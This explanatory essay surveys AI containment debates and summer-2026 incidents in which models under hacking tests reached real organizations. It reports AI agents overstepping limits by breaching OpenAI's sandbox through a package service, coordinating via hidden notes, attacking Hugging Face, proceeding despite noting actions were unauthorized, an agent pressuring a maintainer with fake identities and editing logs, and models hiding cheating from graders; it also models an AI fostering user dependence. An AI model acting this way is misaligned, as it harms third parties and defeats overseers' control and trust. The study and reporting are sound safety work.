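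An embedded evaluator works inside the company instead. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company doesn't simply publish it. Evaluators can read it and tell the public what they conclude.

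Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

OpenAI chose four organizations and gave each a narrow job, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Transluce, a nonprofit research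 laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It lists the terms of this review in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the company may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see, including internal tools | Its conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Publication of non-public details |
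| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, including the limits on its work | Publication of confidential evidence; confirmation of what staff said |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from one training run | Its findings, possibly after a delay | Publication of confidential details |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and their unedited reasoning; selected tests | A report on released models only | Further access; particular Transluce staff; publication of non-public details |
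| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Lessons and findings as the work goes on | Publication of confidential details |

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can look into the claim but can't yet publish it.

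Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage the employees with the most to tell. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

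The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also includes a commitment to use outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by the end of January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are ready, and neither deadline determines what the auditors may see or publish, or what the companies may refuse them.

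### What the first embedded evaluators found

METR's early work at Anthropic gives some idea of how useful this access is. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks holding some fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

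METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Outside reviews are useful because a company has an interest in deciding that its models haven't crossed a threshold.

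However, the public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, since RAND found that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some techniques, but the redactions mean readers must now trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered.

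Whether METR deserves that trust is also in dispute. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, METR has too few people, and it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection seems the most serious. A bank can't remove its supervisor over an unwelcome finding, because the supervisor's access comes from the law, but an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has a reason to be careful not to displease the company, even if it isn't paid.

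Each evaluator given access is also another organization that attackers can target. METR has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working with outsiders can also lead to mistakes. For example, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left models under test connected to the internet.

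### One guarded facility

If AI is safer when fewer organizations have access to it, the logical end point is to allow only one. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international institution to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it jointly, share the benefits and enforce a ban on such work everywhere else. Shevlane suggests a milder option, a central service that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities.

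If ten developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of having their weights stolen, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10 percent. A single site with the same level of security would keep the chance at 1 percent. The site could also afford the expensive protections in the SL5 draft. And since its scientists would have no rivals to beat, they could stop for a year if a test went badly.

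These advantages depend on the ban. If the facility operated alongside ten existing developers, it would add an eleventh place where a model could be stolen. If the ban worked, spy agencies around the world would concentrate on one building. Nobody outside would have a comparable system to check the facility's work or help contain its mistakes, and whoever controlled the building would be extraordinarily powerful.

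### Power that few people can see

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that a company can use its best model internally long before it tells anyone that the model exists. If the model speeds up the company's research, the next one arrives sooner and speeds it up further. Outsiders would judge the company by its public products while its internal models pulled further ahead, and governments might find out only after the company had become too powerful to restrain. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed makes this worry more concrete than it was in 2025.

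Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what a small group might do with such a lead. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced these people could remove that protection, particularly if they were trained, openly or secretly, to be loyal to one leader. A group with exclusive access to the best systems could also use them to plan and to attack its opponents' computers while nobody else had comparable systems for defence. The remedies they propose include checking models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the same capabilities, though wider access conflicts directly with the idea that giving fewer organizations access is safer.

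Shevlane anticipated part of this objection and doubted that publishing a model spreads power evenly. When handcuffs become widely available, the police gain the most because they are the ones with the legal right to use them. An employee can't turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. Publishing a model lets everybody use it but gives nobody a say over how others use it, and he argues that governments or independent bodies would have to set the rules on access to provide that say. This is a good answer to the claim that open release is automatically democratic, but a much weaker one to Davidson and colleagues, who worry about a group that already controls the best systems and may not follow the rules.

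Outside scrutiny can reduce the secrecy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models and explained how they used and monitored AI, so at least a few outsiders knew what existed. An evaluator who is present for months also has a fair chance of noticing that a company has quietly stopped following its own procedures. But each of the four companies decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish what it learns about that model. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may well act on them, but the public won't know whether action was needed.

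Scrutiny also doesn't give more organizations access to the capability. Evaluators who read every document at a company still can't make it share a model with a hospital, and they can't stop its leaders from misusing one. A law could give evaluators a right of access and give someone the power to act on their findings. But Davidson and colleagues include heads of government among the people who might use AI to seize power, so at least some of the evaluators would need to report to a legislature or a court.

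## The case that distance moves risk instead of reducing it

Every form of distance relies on somebody outside the boundary, such as a gatekeeper, a reviewer, a vetted customer or an evaluator. Critics argue that distance moves much of the risk to these people, or to developers who never set up a boundary. Their arguments vary a lot in strength, and the most mathematical one is probably the weakest.

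### Safe but useless

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present a dilemma in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A developer can make an AI safe by stopping it from affecting the world, for instance by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete, but then it can't cure cancer or do anything else the developer wanted. If the developer lets some of the AI's work out, the AI affects the world through whoever carries out that work.

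Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. The developer hopes she will bring back technology that no human could have invented, so she has to follow instructions she doesn't fully understand. At that point, they write, the AI has Alice's arms and legs.

Alice can let the risk out by building what the AI designed, even if she is completely incorruptible and never opens the box. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a clever AI could talk its way out, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

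The best reply is that Alice doesn't need to know how the AI found an answer if she can check it, which is the principle behind machine-checked mathematics. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Bostrom with the further suggestion of checking a random sample when answers take a lot of work to check.

Sampling works well against an AI that is often wrong. Suppose it designs 1,000 machine parts and engineers test 200 of them at random. If ten designs are dangerous, the engineers have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. But a misaligned AI might need only one dangerous design, and the engineers would have a 20 percent chance of finding it.

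Even a full check covers only the effects that somebody thought to look for. Yudkowsky and Soares want to know that an invention does what it is supposed to do and nothing else, and the "nothing else" is usually the hard part:

| What the AI produces | What people can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery schedule | Distances and arrival times | Very little, and a bad schedule is easy to replace |
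| A program with an exact specification | A proof that it meets the specification | Anything the specification left out |
| A cancer drug | Whether tumours shrink in a trial | Harm that takes ten years to appear |
| A microbe that eats plastic | Whether it eats plastic in a sealed tank | What it does in the sea, where nobody can recall it |

So the reply covers a lot of valuable work, including most things people can specify exactly or test on a small scale and withdraw. It doesn't cover an invention that is both too strange to understand and too widespread to undo. A developer could refuse to build anything of that sort, which would give up some of the benefits but not all of them. Usefulness and safety therefore trade off by degrees, except at the extremes, where a developer has to choose between them.

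The box in *The AGI Containment Problem* is meant for testing an AI before anyone uses it. This mostly avoids the dilemma, because researchers take away only knowledge about the AI and nobody has to build what it designed. However, a misaligned AI would have a reason to do well on the tests.

### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI and statistics, argues that AIs limited to giving advice will lose out to agents, because agents are more useful and learn better.

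The commercial half of the argument starts from the idea that people want tasks done for them. Karnofsky's model of a safe tool was Google Maps, but people who ask for directions want to reach their destination and would gladly avoid driving there themselves. Keeping a person involved also slows the system down. If human approval takes half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed.

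People may eventually make the results worse, too. In "advanced chess", people play with a program's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

The other half of the argument is that an AI that chooses what to observe can learn from far less data. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to the nearest degree, where between 0 and 1,000 degrees a new material melts. An AI would need roughly a thousand results if the tests were run at random temperatures. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500 degrees, halve the range every time and finish in about ten tests. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It reached professional level by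 predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself. In principle, an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose only to answer questions, as a tool does.

A tool AI might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes an AI that looks for the best plan within its owner's resources. The AI may well be the most capable of those resources, so the best plan could be to use it as an agent.

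But most of the learning advantages on Gwern's list don't require access to the outside world. An AI on a sealed computer can choose which training examples to study, or how long to think about a problem. AlphaGo, for example, learned by playing copies of itself on a simulated board. A developer could therefore keep the AI sealed off and still get much of the benefit, although somebody would have to run the melting-point tests. But the AI would become more like an agent, and Gwern warns that a sufficiently good planner may come up with dangerous strategies by itself.

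The commercial argument is harder to answer. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, and lists a 2019 report by Drexler which argues that specialized tools will win in the market anyway. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues the opposite, that companies are building agents because their users want them. Gwern is predicting what buyers will choose when free to, so a rule that bound every buyer could defeat the argument, though a single company's good intentions probably couldn't.

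### One careful developer among many

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) points out that successfully containing one developer's AI may achieve little if another group later sets its own AI free on purpose.

People might release a confined AI, or put it in charge, for several reasons. A company could expect to make more money with an AI in charge, or fear losing to a rival that already has one. Researchers might believe, rightly or wrongly, that their AI is safe. Others might see the AI as something like a child and think it wrong to confine it. A dying person, or a government losing a war, might take even a small chance that the AI would save them. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) adds criminals and terrorists to the list of people who might do this. The prospect of large losses doesn't always deter companies. The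 trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, and firms still trust automated systems with enormous sums.

One careful developer may make little difference. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of setting a dangerous AI free.

| What the developers do | Chance that at least one dangerous AI gets free |
|---|---|
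| Nothing changes | 65% |
| One contains its AI perfectly | 61% |
| All ten halve their own chance | 40% |

A mediocre safeguard that everyone uses does much more here than a perfect one that a single developer uses.

The usual reply is that this objection counts against every approach to safety. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* notes that if researchers learn to build an AI with good aims, somebody could probably use the same methods to build one with bad aims. Even if one developer learned to give its AI good aims perfectly, the nine others could still build a dangerous one.

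That is true, but the objection applies more strongly to distance than to good aims. An AI with good aims might be as useful as one without them, in which case other developers would have little reason to refuse the method. Distance usually makes an AI less useful, so customers can end up going to developers with fewer limits. The objection is much weaker if the careful developer uses its contained AI to protect everybody, for example by verifying the software that runs power stations.

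### Losing control by taking advice

Sotala also describes how an AI could stay in its box and still end up in charge. Some military robots locate hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers come to shoot wherever the robot points, they are no longer really choosing the targets, and giving the robot a gun would change little. Officials have another reason to defer, because it is hard to blame them for following a system with a good record.

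Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, the same could happen in every state.

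People could lose political influence to AI without any AI planning it or breaking out of anything. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, then how to draft them, and eventually what the existing law is. Each request could be sensible, since the AI might give better answers than the civil service. The politicians would still hold office and sign the bills. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A country that could still dismiss its AI advisers and govern itself hasn't reached that point.

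Attempts to fix a problem caused by AI can move the risk somewhere else. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them with taxes on AI companies, they keep their incomes. But the state, which used to depend on their work, now has economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns the part about advice into mathematics. Let ε be the share of a person's decisions that follow the AI's advice. After each message,

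new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The AI's reward is the person's approval. In every round it can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more dependent.

In Oberman's worked example, reliance doesn't fade. A message that builds dependence immediately lowers the AI's approval by 0.1 points and leads the person to follow its advice on 1 percent of the decisions they still make alone. People who rely on the AI rate it more highly, so the first such message adds 0.01 points in every later round. Approval in each round counts 5 percent less than in the one before, so making up the initial loss takes 15 later rounds. The AI therefore builds reliance only in sessions of at least 16 rounds and just answers in shorter ones. With no limit on the session, Oberman's formulas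 imply that the AI does best to build reliance for 64 rounds, by which time the person follows its advice on about 47 percent of decisions.

An inspection on launch day would find nothing wrong, since nobody relies on the AI yet. Inspecting each message might not help, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway. Oberman finds that an enforced ceiling on reliance limits how much more control a person can lose, and that short sessions without memory can remove the AI's reason to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice people have already followed, and both make the AI less useful. If a whole society used the AI, the people enforcing the ceiling would also be users.

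In this deliberately crude model, a person either obeys the advice or ignores it, and never uses it to form a better plan. The incentive comes from rewarding approval, so it wouldn't apply to a system such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, though people could still lose skills they stopped using. Following advice isn't bad in itself, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, explicitly separates deference from disempowerment. It warns that teams of people and AIs might outcompete people working alone even when the teams' work reflects human values less well.

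Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is the most direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, as though people would do nothing as their influence disappeared. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls deployment more tightly. A uniform, worldwide loss of human influence therefore seems unlikely to him.

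Jedlička makes a good case against inevitability, but his examples are less reassuring about AI advice. The textile workers knew exactly what they had lost, but a minister who signs whatever the AI drafts still has the job, and voters may see no change. Jedlička also expects resistance to bring serious social conflict, which is itself a risk.

Another reply, at least as important for distance, is that much of the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires AIs to do the work of employees, soldiers and officials, and a strictly isolated AI couldn't do most of that work. Such isolation would slow that part of the scenario, but it wouldn't protect people from losing control through the AI's advice.

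### What a theorem about halting can show

Some critics claim to have proved that containment is impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base their proof on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. The new proof shows that a perfect test for harm would do what Turing ruled out:

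1. Suppose somebody has a procedure that always decides correctly whether running a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, sealed off from the world, and any input. Nobody knows whether T will stop.
3. Write a new program that runs T on that input and, once T has stopped, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. So the test for harm would also reveal whether T stops. Since no procedure can do that for every T, no perfect test for harm exists.

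Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. If so, nobody could have a general method for deciding whether its next action was safe.

The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and researchers have verified an entire operating system. Developers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and it might still outperform people at everything people normally do.

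The theorem also rules out only a test that never allows a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. A cautious test can reject any program it can't show to be harmless. It could reject the program in step 3 after detecting the harmful instruction at the end. That would be a mistake if T ran forever, because the program would never reach that instruction, but the only loss would be some usefulness. A test that rejected everything would never let harm through. Neither would the dozen metres of concrete, which work without predicting anything about the program.

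Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate tests are possible and that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, but they doubt that such restrictions could suit a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty. Their doubt is reasonable, and CSER agrees that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees. But it is a practical worry about how much a cautious test would have to reject, and the theorem gives no estimate of that.

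Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* that limits on what an AI can do are "at best temporary safety measures", and that anything short of complete safety is inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. Many advocates of containment say something close to the first claim. The second is an odd standard, because cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 1 percent would be an enormous achievement, even though 1 percent is still far too high.

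### Three questions of fact

Logic alone won't settle whether distance reduces total risk. The two sides mostly part over three factual questions, which correspond to the three routes by which harm can arrive:

- **Do boundaries hold?** Advocates need real barriers, run by busy staff who make mistakes, to stop most of what an AI might do directly. If these barriers often fail, distance doesn't deliver even the benefit that critics usually grant it.
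- **Do people who take an AI's advice keep their own judgment?** Alice is a safeguard if she rejects bad designs, and a pair of hands if she builds whatever she receives. The same goes for ministers and their advisers.
- **Do developers keep the distance when it costs them money?** Gwern and Sotala expect them to give it up or lose to others who do. If most developers keep it, or a law makes them, the harm from unrestricted AIs may not rise much at all.

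## Whether isolation holds in practice

Until the summer of 2026, people arguing about whether boundaries hold had little evidence beyond thought experiments and analogies. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models had acted against real organizations during tests of hacking ability. The models had instructions to break into practice targets only.

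### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents spanning six runs, or about one run in 23,500. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside testing partners. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the connection was open.

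In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It got into a database and reached several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

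Any count of breaches includes only those that somebody looked for. Logs of these incidents existed, but nobody had read them closely enough. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI disclosed its own case, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed anything. The review also missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August and disclosed in September. That incident brought the total to seven runs.

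### A broken barrier at OpenAI

The sandboxes where OpenAI tested its models couldn't reach the internet directly, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service. They then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

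The shared service also let agents that were supposed to work alone leave notes for one another, so they could use each other's discoveries. OpenAI's August technical report shows how many chances the company had to stop the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on the shared service |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices forbidden internet access and the notes |
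| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocks out the service, and staff rebuild it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sightings and the decision to stop. In early July, staff fixed the flaw they had found and tightened the rules on what agents could ask for, but agents could still reach a service with internet access. About a day after the tests resumed, the agents had found another way through. The people leading the repair also didn't understand the significance of the notes, which colleagues had seen in May.

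### A connection left open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise in July. AISI, which tests models from several developers, had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

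In this case, the sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out of it. But the sandbox didn't limit what the agents did online.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four companies, including Google and Meta, reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly using basic methods.

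| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | No internet | No internet, apart from software packages through an internal service | A sandbox around the agents, with the internet open |
| What failed | Nobody had closed the connection | Agents broke through the internal service | The sandbox held, but nothing restricted the agents online |
| How staff found out | A review of old logs | A security alert, after earlier warnings | A security alert about outgoing data |
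| Gap between groups | Developer and test supplier | Two teams in one company | None that mattered much |

Only OpenAI's case involved models defeating a closed barrier. Preventing that requires a better barrier, whereas a connection nobody closed can be found by checking. But both Anthropic's and OpenAI's boundaries could fail at a single point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had more controls, but its agents needed only one service that sat on both sides of the boundary to cross it.

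The gaps between organizations are just as worrying. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* notes that OpenAI also reported a misconfigured Irregular environment that let models reach the internet. Two rival developers thus had a similar vulnerability because they shared a supplier. Specialist testers can improve testing, but a mistake by one of them can cause the same failure across the industry.

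### The safeguards that the box replaced

In all three cases, the testers had switched off other safeguards or never applied them, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide the ability they wanted to measure. As Anthropic puts it, testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the environment is properly contained.

This is risk transfer inside a single laboratory. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's ordinary safeguards stop 99 percent of the harmful things it tries to do online. If a tester switches them off and relies on isolation instead, the isolation must also stop 99 percent to keep the risk from rising. Isolation that stops 95 percent would let through five times as much harm as the safeguards it replaced.

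The companies' own checks suggest that the missing safeguards would have helped a great deal. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks infrastructure and found that running it with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would also have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both companies ran these checks afterwards, knowing what to look for, and both have an interest in showing that their products are safer than their tests. Even so, the 100-fold figure could be considerably overstated and the reduction would still be large.

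OpenAI had less excuse for leaving out the monitors than the filters. A monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't block the model's actions, so testers can usually leave the monitor on and still measure accurately what the model can do.

However, a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it checks. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run. It caught the other incidents but missed the one with Claude Mythos 5, because it treated the model's mistaken claim that everything was simulated as true.

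### Operational error or misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) That reading had decent support, since testers had told the models they had no internet access and ordered them to attack a target. Practice targets are often designed to look realistic. The models kept to their assigned task, none tried to escape, and the newest stopped when it identified its target as real.

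Researchers at Anthropic then examined the incidents more closely and changed their minds. They replayed Claude Mythos 5's run from various points, altering the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on what the model did, although the model became more likely to mention possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of the same model, without the history, those copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real.

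Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue. The company also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. One reassuring detail from July was that the newest model had stopped during a run, but when researchers replayed that run, the model usually carried on attacking.

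Some evidence still supports the operational reading. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when replays included clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented the most damaging incident.

At the start of its August account, OpenAI called its models' behaviour misaligned. Some agents wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorized and then did it anyway, while others refused to take part. The test made the problem worse because its 898 tasks included 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles improperly.

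Both readings are right. Operational error left a way out, and misaligned behaviour led the models to take it. A spreadsheet program does no harm on a computer with an unnoticed internet connection, because it never looks for one. A model that keeps trying everything it can reach will eventually find the connection, and the same small mistake becomes a breach. The September revision therefore makes isolation both more necessary and harder to get right.

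None of the cases tested isolation against an AI that was trying to escape for its own purposes. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. The worst-behaved agent at AISI did edit its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and some of OpenAI's models tried to hide their cheating from the system that graded them, but they too were trying to finish a task. A patient system that hid its intentions would be harder to contain than any of these.

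### What older records add

Air gaps have been used for longer than AI sandboxes, with mixed results. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that could spread on USB drives. It had reached an Iranian uranium plant with no internet connection and damaged perhaps a thousand centrifuges there. It also infected around 100,000 computers, most of them unrelated to uranium work.

In *Jumping the air gap* (2021), Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz of the security company ESET counted 17 sets of malicious software that attackers had built over 15 years to reach air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives. People who work on an isolated network still have to bring in updates and take out results, and attackers used those transfers. OpenAI's agents got out in much the same way, through the service that brought in software packages. The routes for bringing in software and data therefore deserve at least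 as much attention as the barrier around the network.

It is hard to turn these 17 cases into a failure rate because nobody knows how many air-gapped networks exist or how many attacks went unnoticed. The attackers were also trying to break in from outside, often with a government's resources, whereas a confined AI starts inside and may have no outside help. But unlike a USB drive, the AI can talk to the staff.

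Infection records from high-containment biology laboratories allow a rough estimate of how often isolation fails. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, cited American records of four infections among laboratory workers in at most 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year). That is about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. With 100 such laboratories, the chance of at least one infection is about 18 percent every year.

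Most laboratory infections do not spread beyond the worker. A 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe* by Blacksell and colleagues found reports of 309 people infected in laboratories worldwide between 2000 and 2021, and of 16 pathogen escapes. Some did spread further. In the year after the SARS epidemic ended in 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, and the Beijing infections led to an outbreak of nine cases, including one death. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus reached English farms, probably through leaking drains at Pirbright, a site shared by a research institute and a vaccine company. Like Anthropic and Irregular, the two organizations depended on shared infrastructure.

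The comparison with viruses misleads in both directions. A capable model may test every connection it has for a way out, which a virus can't do, so laboratory escape rates could be much too optimistic. But a model's escape can also be easier to stop. An escaped virus multiplies without help and can't be recalled, while a model that reaches the internet without copying its weights still runs on its developer's machines and can be switched off. AISI ended its incident within an hour of the alert by shutting down every run.

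Biologists also use four levels of laboratory containment, with stricter levels for more dangerous organisms. AI testers had no equivalent practice. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### Better attackers and better locks

Models have improved a great deal since July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, never did. In April, the most any model had done was beat a small, weakly defended network.

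The builders of the new network planted no weaknesses in it. Its design had also passed through a security review, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the models had to find faults that reviewers had missed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If its true success rate were below about 78 percent, the chance of that result would be less than 1 in 20.

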